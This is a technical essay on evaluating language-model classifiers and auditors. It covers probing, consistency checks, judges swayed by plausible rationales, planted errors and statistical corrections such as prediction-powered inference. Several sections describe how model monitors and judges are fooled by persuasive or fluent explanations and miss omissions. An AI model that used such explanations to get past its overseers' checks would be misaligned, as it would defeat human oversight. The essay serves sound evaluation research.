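Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, objected that truth is only one of many features that take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Any yes-or-no property of a message can define such a feature. For example, p₊ could be 1 and p₋ could be 0 when the message contains the word "doctor", and the reverse when it doesn't. The quantity in step 3 would then be exactly zero for every message, which is the best possible score, even though the labels track the word "doctor" rather than medical advice.

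A real probe can use only features it can read from the activations, so the proof alone doesn't show that the method fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. When they added one of two random words to the end of film reviews, the probes often learned to detect which word was there instead of whether the review was good or bad. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often tracked her opinion. The method seems to find the most prominent suitable feature, which need not be the truth.

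Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offered a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They first group items with similar activations, then do the subtraction in step 2 separately within each group. If all the reviews ending in one random word fall into the same group, that word no longer distinguishes any of them, and the probe has to rely on some other difference. This made the probes considerably more accurate when such distractions were present. The team says the method doesn't solve the problem of separating the model's own knowledge from what a character it is simulating would believe.

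It also wouldn't help with the sick dogs. The definition "asks for medical advice about a person or an animal" takes opposite values for the two versions of each item, just as the correct definition does. If the model understands the category that way, there is no stray word or opinion to subtract, and the probe will probably return the same wrong label as the classifier. Probing a second model might not expose the error either, since Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of probes on different models were about as correlated as the errors in the models' own answers.

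## How consistency checks reward plausible errors

Suppose 96% of a classifier's rationales pass an audit. That pass rate depends at least as much on how lenient the audit is as on how accurate the labels are.

### What a high pass rate proves

In the running example, the classifier labels 860 of 1,000 messages correctly and 140 wrongly. If the audit passes 97% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones, the results are:

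| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 834 | 126 | 960 | 13.1% |
| Flagged | 26 | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| All | 860 | 140 | 1,000 | 14.0% |

Accuracy is 86.9% among the labels that passed the audit, compared with 86% among all the labels, so a pass is almost no evidence that a label is right. A flag is more informative. About 35% of the flagged labels are wrong, so a reviewer who reads them finds errors two and a half times as often as one who reads labels at random. But the flagged labels include only 14 of the 140 errors.

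The pass rate also barely changes with the classifier's accuracy. If only half the labels were right, the same audit would pass 93.5% of them, and if every label were wrong, it would still pass 90%. A better audit that passed only half of the wrong labels would have a lower overall pass rate, 90.4%, and 92.3% of the labels it passed would be correct. An evaluator who sees the pass rate rise after a change to the prompt can't tell whether the labels have improved or the rationales have merely become more convincing.

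An audit could plausibly pass 90% of wrong labels. In Jin and Chen's study, an audit that checked only whether rationales supported their verdicts would have passed at least 85 of 96 wrong rejections by GPT-4o. An audit that also checks the premises should do better, unless reading the rationale makes the auditor less critical.

### Explanations that lower the bar

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how much an explanation changes a model's verdict on an answer. They asked 14 image-reading models to judge GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The judges saw the image but no reference answer, and rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely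 correct". Only the explanations shown with the answers changed between tests.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation of a different item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

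To produce the plain justifications, GPT-5.4 mini received the image, the question and the answer, then explained why that was the answer. A classifier does much the same when a prompt asks for a label first and then a reason.

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority, and worked no better than the plain justifications. Across the techniques, the strength of the rhetoric did not correlate with the fall in rejections, so an auditor would gain little by watching for manipulative language. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, adding a plausible one led to acceptance in 36–39% of cases, compared with 10% for generic filler.

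Most of this was not visible in overall accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. In a collection where most labels are right, accuracy would rise. If the average rates for plain justifications applied to the 1,000 chatbot messages, the judges' accuracy would rise from 72% to 79%, but they would also accept 98 of the 140 wrong labels instead of 81. An evaluator who tested an auditor on such a sample and looked only at accuracy would conclude that showing it the rationales had helped.

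Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible effects. The theory treats each judge as giving every answer a private score for how right it looks, and accepting the answers above some bar. Explanations could change how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones (discriminability, d′), or they could move the bar (the criterion, c). Both follow from the two rejection rates:

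d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means the judge accepts more readily. With plausible explanations, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and it fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, with confidence intervals that included zero. So the explanations made the judges accept more readily without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. The result for d′ is less certain than the result for c. The interval for plain justifications ran from −0.16 to +0.26, which leaves room for a fairly large change in either direction, because the average rejection rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5 without explanations.

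The last two rows of the table are controls. Generic filler, which had the form of an explanation but no content specific to the item, made the judges slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different item made all 14 judges much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. The judges were therefore responding to what the explanation said in support of the particular answer, not just to the presence of text. They were asked only whether the answer was right, but the quality of the explanation affected their verdicts in both directions.

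Two judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with a plain explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini's threshold for accepting an answer shifted by about the same small amount with filler as with real explanations, so their content seems to have made little difference. Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but filler produced some of the same improvement, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reasons themselves. On a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, plain explanations lowered Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

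### Partial remedies

Cai and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the judge's prompt. Ten judges had rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when these came without explanations and 24.4% when they came with persuasive ones. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second figure to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biased or persuasive made almost no difference. Three quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two of the ten judges, both small Gemma models, so an evaluator would have to test the instruction on the model they use as a judge.

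Hiding the rationale works more reliably. One call can judge the label using only the message and the definition, and a separate call can then check the rationale.

If the judge must see both the answer and the explanation, it probably helps to keep them separate. Explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by about 14 points out of 100 when shown separately, and by 20–23 points when merged with the answer into a single response. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer also made wrong answers more convincing. On the photographs, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate from 73.0% to 57.5%, and adding the box lowered it to 50.3%, even though the box only showed where the object was. Accurate quotations in a rationale may have a similar effect, because a hurried auditor could take the presence of the quoted words in the message as a sign that the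 label is right.

### From pictures to text

The effect is probably smaller when a strong model audits labels on short messages. Models often rely too heavily on text when it conflicts with an image, and a message is easier to recheck than an X-ray. The questions were also hard, and the judges answered only 52% of them correctly on their own. On a set of easy questions, which they answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers only from 84% to about 77%. Rejection rates fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open-weight judges, which had at most 32 billion parameters, and by 4–13 points for four of the six commercial judges. The commercial judges all ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning might make them harder to persuade, although asking six of the open-weight judges to reason before answering reduced the effect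 only a little.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) describes a similar test without images. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Ten judges then decided whether each answer was correct, with and without seeing Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. The table shows four of the judges, with the paper's error figures converted from shares of all 500 answers into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

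| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, became much more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while DeepSeek and Claude became stricter. Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors. That is partly true, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers. Claude also came to reject 44% of the right answers, and the gap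 between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank. Of these three judges, only DeepSeek widened that gap.

The strong judges' resistance also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge passed more answers after reading the reasoning. A classifier built on a current model writes at least as fluently as DeepSeek-V3.1, so its reasoning may easily sway an auditor of similar ability.

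In another experiment, the team inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into normal reasoning. Putting them at the start cut the share of answers that GPT-4o passed from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that DeepSeek passed from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were right. The statements had no bearing on any answer, so the judges must have treated a disjointed explanation as evidence of a wrong answer. If so, they will also treat a smooth explanation as evidence of a right one, which makes them poor auditors of language models, because these write smoothly whether or not they are right.

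### Lenient validators

An auditor can still be lenient when it has to write out an analysis before deciding. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. People had reviewed nearly 6,000 of the comments and marked about 7.5% as invalid, mostly because they suggested something incorrect. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones.

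An audit that passed 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones would pass about 94% of comments overall, but it would raise the share that are valid only from 92.5% among all comments to 94.0% among those it passed.

Adding auditors doesn't help much, because they miss the same errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 models (a figure caption in the paper gives around 29%). If each model had missed 80% of the invalid comments independently of the others, only about 4% would have got past all 14. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four models objected worked better, catching 30.9% of the invalid comments and passing 95.5% of the valid ones. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number, and using human labels to correct the models' estimates directly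 worked better still.

Newer judge models can also overrate answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that explains policies to students, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores for sticking to the source text were nearly the same (1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from the people), but GPT-5.4 gave higher scores for correctness (an average of 1.44, compared with 1.24 from the people). The study is small, but the pattern fits the audit questions. A model can check that a text supports an answer and still overrate the answer's correctness.

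Auditors also overlook missing steps in reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted some of the middle steps from 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems. Three models then rated how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average rating was still around 3. The same models did much better on a narrower task. Shown a single step and everything before it, they caught 83–95% of the steps that the team had made illogical, but also wrongly flagged 10–30% of the sound ones. An auditor will therefore probably catch more by checking each premise separately than by grading the whole rationale.

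### When the auditor would make the same mistake

Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, offer the simpler explanation that in many of these failures the judge doesn't know the answer. They wrote a test of 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers by human experts, and had experts mark models' responses as correct or incorrect. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on the questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving them the experts' answers largely removed the problem. A judge's overall agreement with people can hide this weakness, especially if the judge can answer most of the questions.

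The same goes for an auditor that misreads the definition as the classifier did. Knowing the right answer helps a judge but doesn't fully protect it from error. On the easy questions in Cai's study, judges that knew the answer still accepted more wrong ones after reading a persuasive case for them.

Without a reference answer for each message, the evaluator can instead give the auditor a list of rulings on difficult cases, such as "questions about pets don't count". The list provides an outside standard that neither model has to work out for itself, but it covers only the difficulties that someone has already noticed.

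### Choosing for consistency

The problem gets worse when people use consistency checks to choose a prompt, a model or a training method, and not just to measure a classifier, because there is more than one way to remove a contradiction.

Suppose that 60 of the classifier's 140 errors are on messages whose label changes when someone rewords the prompt, and that the other 80 occur with every wording. An engineer edits the prompt until no label changes. If all 60 messages settle on the right label, 80 errors remain. If half of them do, 110 remain, and if none do, all 140 remain. The contradictions disappear in all three cases, but the errors fall by 43%, 21% or 0%. Some messages that the classifier first labelled correctly may also have been unstable and settled on the wrong label, which would add errors. The three prompts have the same consistency score, so the score can't help the engineer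 choose between them.

Choosing the most consistent prompt may even favour the worst one. The rule "flag any message that names a drug or a symptom" is wrong, but it is easier to apply consistently than a definition that requires judgement about who the patient is and what the user wants. A prompt that happens to push the model towards the simple rule will produce fewer contradictions than one that gets the model to attempt the real task. Its rationales will also pass more audits, because a drug name is easy to cite.

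Some evidence from earlier studies fits this. Training Gorbett's probes for consistency usually made contradictions a poorer guide to the remaining errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that consistency seems a natural way to choose between two models with similar benchmark scores, particularly when a model has to check its own work. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to answer it. They found that more consistent models tended to make more physician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This is the opposite of what someone selecting for consistency hopes for, although with only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the link.

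### The best case for coherence

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a method that selects labels for coherence and gets good results. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for the set of labels with the highest score, where:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

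Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. For each item, the model sees every other item with its label and gives a probability to the label in question. The logarithms of these probabilities are then added up. The weight α sets how much this counts compared with contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search goes step by step:

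1. Give a few items, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another item and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, switch to the consistent combination of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The team then trained the model on its own labels and tested it on new items with known answers. The table compares the results with those from training on other labels and from contrast-consistent search, the probing method of Burns and colleagues.

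| Task | Reference or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not reported |

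On three of the tasks, training on ICM's labels was almost as good as training on correct ones. On the task of judging which reply was better, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels, which came from one worker per item. It also beat training on GPT-4o's labels on every task, even though each of those labels was a majority vote over ten runs and GPT-4o had already learned from a great deal of human feedback. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of these results, so they reran the search on a copy of the data with the answers removed, and a co-author replicated the results with separate code.

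Mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success. Contrast-consistent search, which only avoids contradictions, did much worse. Removing the penalty for contradictions from ICM made its results on the misconceptions only moderately worse. But on the comparison of replies, ICM then almost always ended up giving every item the same label. Identical labels are perfectly predictable, so choosing labels for predictability alone can produce this result. Avoiding contradictions does not guarantee accuracy either. When five people labelled some of the blog posts, their labels contained no contradictions but were right only 60% of the time.

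ICM also requires the model to already have the intended concept and associate it with the task. To demonstrate this, the team counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model did not associate the sun with good poetry, so making its labels more coherent could not lead to the intended ones.

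ICM also helped a smaller model less. On the misconceptions benchmark, it matched training on correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but fell moderately short with the 8-billion version. The team can't rule out that Llama had seen some of the benchmark answers in its original training, because nobody outside its developer has access to the data. But they got good results on a task where this was very unlikely, training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant with no human labels. It scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, though another Claude model did the scoring.

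### How far coherence tracks truth

Most of the evidence suggests that such cases are unusual and that coherent labels are normally better ones. In the financial questions that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova studied, consistent answers were much more likely to be right, and Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. A model learns from an enormous amount of text by people who mostly use words such as "true" and "helpful" in similar ways, so the simplest pattern that fits all its labels will often be the one people had in mind.

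*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalises this argument. It treats coherence as the joint probability that the original model gives to a whole set of behaviours, and proves that increasing coherence improves a model when the original model approximates the process that generated the data well. This supports the reply, but only under that condition. An evaluator who already knew that the model's concept of a medical question matched the definition would have much less need for an evaluation.

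In one of their tests, ICM's researchers corrupted correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's labels. Llama did considerably better with ICM's labels as examples than with the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, this helps with training because the errors don't confuse the model, but it makes evaluation harder because the model will repeat and defend those errors and fail to notice them in an audit.

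How much this matters depends on whether the definition follows ordinary usage. For "is this solution correct?" it does, and coherence is a good guide. Many classification schemes deliberately depart from ordinary usage, for example by excluding animals from medical advice, and these departures somewhat resemble the preference for poems about the sun. The prompt can state them, which the poem test did not, but a model may still apply the everyday category. Labels for that category could score as highly for coherence as the intended ones, although someone who read a few of the messages about pets could immediately tell them apart.

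## Planted cases and small labelled samples

Someone who knows that the definition excludes pets can tell from one message that the label for Bella, the limping dog, is wrong. An evaluator can't judge every message this way, but judging a few can reveal a good deal about the rest. The evaluator can plant cases with known answers and see how many errors a check catches, or have people label a small random sample and use their labels to correct the classifier's totals.

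### Planting errors

Planted cases can test any check that flags suspicious labels, whether it uses repeated runs, a second model or a reasoning audit. The evaluator mixes them with ordinary items so that the auditor can't tell them apart. For the chatbot messages, they could include:

| Planted case | Example |
|---|---|
| A wrong label with a fluent rationale | Label a question about a cat's tablets "medical" and have a model write the most convincing rationale it can |
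| A rationale from a different item | Attach the sore-throat rationale to a message about a rash |
| A new item whose label is known by construction | Write a message about a rabbit with a cough, which can't be medical under the definition |
| An edit that must change the label | Change "my daughter" to "my dog" in a question about a cough |

The new and edited messages also test the classifier, which should label both correctly. Shuffled rationales are probably the easiest to catch, as they were for the judges in Cai's study. Shuffling mainly identifies auditors that don't compare the rationale with the message at all.

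Planting is sometimes the only way to get known errors. Nobody had labelled the mistakes in models' reasoning about software vulnerabilities, so *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tested its auditor by injecting errors into valid reasoning.

The evaluator also needs correct labels in the test, because the catch rate (the share of wrong labels that the check flags) means little without the false-alarm rate (the share of right labels that it flags). *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied model judges that look for mistakes in clinical notes. On a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, telling a judge to check for completeness as well made it flag more texts, whether or not they contained errors. Its catch rate rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 52.8% to 72.9%, so the difference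 between the two fell from 35 to 24 percentage points.

An average catch rate can also hide a type of error that the check never catches. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A simple rule-based checker found nine cases of the same kind among 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. This checker caught only 71% of the planted faults by itself, but adding it to a majority vote of model judges raised the catch rate of the vote from 87% to 97%.

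Model judges are particularly weak at detecting missing information. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a planted error, and measured how often each version scored the flawed note lower. The versions did so for 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but for only 50–63% when it was a deletion. Guessing would score 50%. A test of a reasoning audit should therefore include rationales that leave out an inconvenient fact, such as that the patient eats kibble.

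The test should also match the conditions in which the check will run. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for planted errors in documents. The model found 50% of the errors when it read one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist.

### Checking that a planted error is an error

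Planted cases can be faulty. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test set in which a language model wrote the false answers. A setting meant for a different step cut some of them to a few words, so they no longer worked as false answers. If the evaluator makes each case by applying a fixed edit to a correct text, a program can compare the two texts and confirm that the edit is there. In Ballı's trial, this comparison caught every case of a similar fault.

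Even a correctly applied edit may not change which label is correct. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the failures still contained the fact in some form or no longer read naturally. Similarly, changing "my daughter" to "my dog" achieves little if the message later mentions her teacher. Someone should read the edited messages before using them.

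### From flags to an error rate

With both rates, the evaluator can estimate how many labels are wrong. The labels that a check flags are a mixture of errors and false alarms:

flag rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for model judges.

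Take the lenient audit from the previous section, which catches 10% of wrong labels and flags 3% of right ones. The classifier is wrong on 14% of messages, so the audit flags 3.98% of them (0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 3%). The evaluator sees only the 3.98% and works backwards:

(3.98 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 0.14

Now suppose that the planted errors are easier to catch than the classifier's own, and the audit catches 40% of them. The same flags then give:

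(3.98 − 3) / (40 − 3) ≈ 0.026

The evaluator would report an error rate of 2.6%, less than a fifth of the true figure, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

Planted errors seem to be easier to catch than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers from AI conferences, then had AI systems review the papers. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On a set of papers withdrawn because of real errors, it found only 16% of the errors, or 26% if raising a similar concern counted. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and some of the withdrawal notes were vague. Fox and colleagues found a smaller difference. One of their judges scored the flawed text lower in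 94% of pairs where they had added or altered statements, and in 83% of pairs with the physician-labelled errors. These tasks also differed, because the second set had no transcript to check the text against.

More outlandish errors are easier to find. The model that Parekh and colleagues tested caught 75% of absurd insertions and 50% of sentences whose meaning had been reversed, though the sample was small.

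Planted errors can look realistic without being representative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of a model's imitations of faulty student programs for real ones. But the model mostly produced textbook mistakes. About two thirds of its mistakes fell into two categories, while 28% of the real students' programs fell into a catch-all "other" category. An auditor could do well on the imitations and still miss many of the real errors.

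The best planted cases are probably the classifier's own past mistakes, with their original rationales. These should come from a random sample that people have read, because any mistakes the audit flagged are ones it is already known to catch.

### When the correction is unstable

The denominator of the formula is the check's acceptance gap. When the gap is small, as with the lenient audit's 0.07, small mistakes in the measured rates can change the estimated error rate a lot. Suppose the evaluator measures the false-alarm rate on 1,000 correct labels and the audit flags 30. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%. The formula gives an error rate of 25% at the lower end of that interval and a negative number at the upper end. If the audit caught half of the wrong labels, the same uncertainty would move the estimate only between 12% and 16%.

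Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how evaluators can go wrong when they also borrow the rates from another setting. Mistral Large judged two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Its acceptance gap was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In Fiedler's tests, using one model's rates to correct both models' scores could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

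The same problem arises when an engineer changes a classifier's prompt. If the new prompt produces more convincing rationales, the audit will catch a smaller share of errors, and the old catch rate will make the new labels look better than they are. The evaluator has to repeat the test after each change. An evaluator who can defend only a range of catch rates should report the corresponding range of error rates, as with the calibrated bounds on prevalence. For the lenient audit, catch rates from 10% to 40% give error rates from 14% down to 2.6%.

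### Correcting totals with a random sample

An audit sample is a set of items chosen at random and labelled by people who haven't seen the classifier's output. It contains the classifier's real errors at about their natural frequency, so evaluators don't have to judge how realistic the errors are.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine such a sample with the classifier's labels for the whole collection. The sample shows how far the classifier's total is off, and the evaluator subtracts the difference:

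corrected share = classifier's share in the collection − (classifier's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Suppose the classifier marks 22% of 10,000 messages as medical. In a random sample of 200 of them, it marks 44 (22%) and people mark 40 (20%). The classifier's share in the sample is two points too high, so the corrected prevalence is 22% − 2% = 20%.

The method requires that the sample be random, or that the evaluator know how it differs from the collection. It needs no assumptions about how the classifier works or which errors it makes. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

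People's labels alone would also have given 20% (40 of 200), so the classifier's labels can help only by making the estimate more precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(variance of the differences / sample size + variance of the classifier's labels / collection size)

The classifier and the people disagree on 28 of the 200 messages, 16 that only the classifier marked and 12 that only the people marked. The variance of the differences is therefore about 0.14, and the standard error is √(0.14/200 + 0.17/10,000), or 2.7 percentage points. With people's labels alone it would be √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points, so running the classifier on 10,000 messages reduces the standard error by about a tenth of a point.

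The saving is small because the classifier is mediocre. People's labels have a variance of 0.16 (prevalence times one minus prevalence), and the method replaces this with the variance of the differences, which is roughly the classifier's error rate. A classifier that was wrong on only 5% of messages would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points. An evaluator using only people's labels would need about 600 of them to match that.

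For a rare category, using the classifier can make the estimate less precise than using people's labels alone. If only 2% of messages are medical, people's labels have a variance of about 0.02, but the difference between their labels and those of a classifier with a 5% error rate has a variance of about 0.05.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the classifier's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in the collection − classifier's share in the sample)

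A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the classifier is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.55, which reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, so the 200 labels give about the precision of 300.

Comparing the share of messages the classifier marks in the sample with the share it marks in the whole collection shows whether the sample was typical. Suppose the sample happened to contain 50 messages that the classifier marked (25%) and 43 that people marked (21.5%). The classifier marks only 22% of the whole collection, so the sample probably contains too many medical messages. With a weight of 0.55, the corrected prevalence is 21.5% + 0.55 × (22% − 25%), or about 19.9%.

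The evaluator could instead use the 200 labels to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to its 22%. This is a poor use of a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples the formula gives a less precise estimate than prediction-powered inference. In the example, the four options compare as follows:

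| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 4.0 points |
| People's labels alone | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 2.3 points |

The classifier's uncorrected estimate of 22% is two percentage points from the true value, closer than many of the corrected estimates would be. But the evaluator cannot know this without a labelled sample, and 200 labels are too few to establish it.

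### How much a judge model can save

To estimate the classifier's accuracy, and not just the prevalence, an evaluator can have a judge model mark every label as right or wrong, then use people's marks on a random sample to correct for the judge's errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can reduce the number of human marks needed for the same precision by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's.

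They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the classifier's labels. However many items the judge marks, 200 human labels combined with its marks then give an estimate at most as precise as 400 human labels alone would. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the judge's right-or-wrong marks and a simple random sample of human labels. A better judge raises the limit, and with one that makes half as many mistakes as the classifier, 200 human labels can be worth up to 800.

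In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain was often well below two. It exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks helped a little.

The lenient audit would save almost no human labelling. Its correlation with the truth is so low that 200 human labels combined with the audit would be only as useful as about 203 human labels alone. The audit that catches half of the wrong labels would raise that to only about 290, even though it gives the right verdict on 90% of labels and the classifier is right on 86%. Dorner and colleagues also prove that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving. For example, a judge that passed every label would agree with people 86% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

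### Reading items that passed

If people label only flagged items, where errors are more common, their labels can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the collection. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used disagreement between models to find faulty answer keys in cybersecurity tests. A second model with access to search checked 998 of the flagged questions and found that 238 of the keys, or 23.8%, were wrong. The paper does not apply this rate to the whole benchmarks, because the flagged questions weren't a random sample.

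The classifier makes 140 errors per 1,000 messages. Someone who read every message the lenient audit flagged would miss 126 of those errors. A random sample of 100 messages that passed the audit would contain about 13 errors.

If a sample of 100 items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, finding no errors in n items gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out an error rate above 1%, an evaluator has to read 300 items and find no errors. In a collection the size of Anthropic's sample of 4.5 million conversations, a 3% error rate would mean 135,000 wrong labels.

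In *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long-running conversations, a model that had played no part in building the dataset audited all 1,533 rows and flagged 443. The team read 119 of the unflagged rows, found no defects in the answers and put the miss rate at no more than about 2.5% (3/119). This is a limit on the share of unflagged rows that are defective, not on the share of defects the auditor missed. If the 119 rows were typical, up to 27 of the 1,090 unflagged rows could still have defective answers. The team checked the written reasons that came with the answers in only 50 unflagged rows and again found no defects, so up to 6% of unflagged rows could have defective reasons.

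People can still read a larger share of the suspicious items, as long as the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Suppose the lenient audit flags 400 of 10,000 messages, and people read 100 of the flagged messages and 200 of the 9,600 that passed. Each flagged message they read represents 4 messages, and each passed message they read represents 48. If they find 35 errors among the flagged messages and 26 among the others, the estimated total is 35 × 4 + 26 × 48 = 1,388 errors, or 13.9%. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be about 20% (61 of 300).

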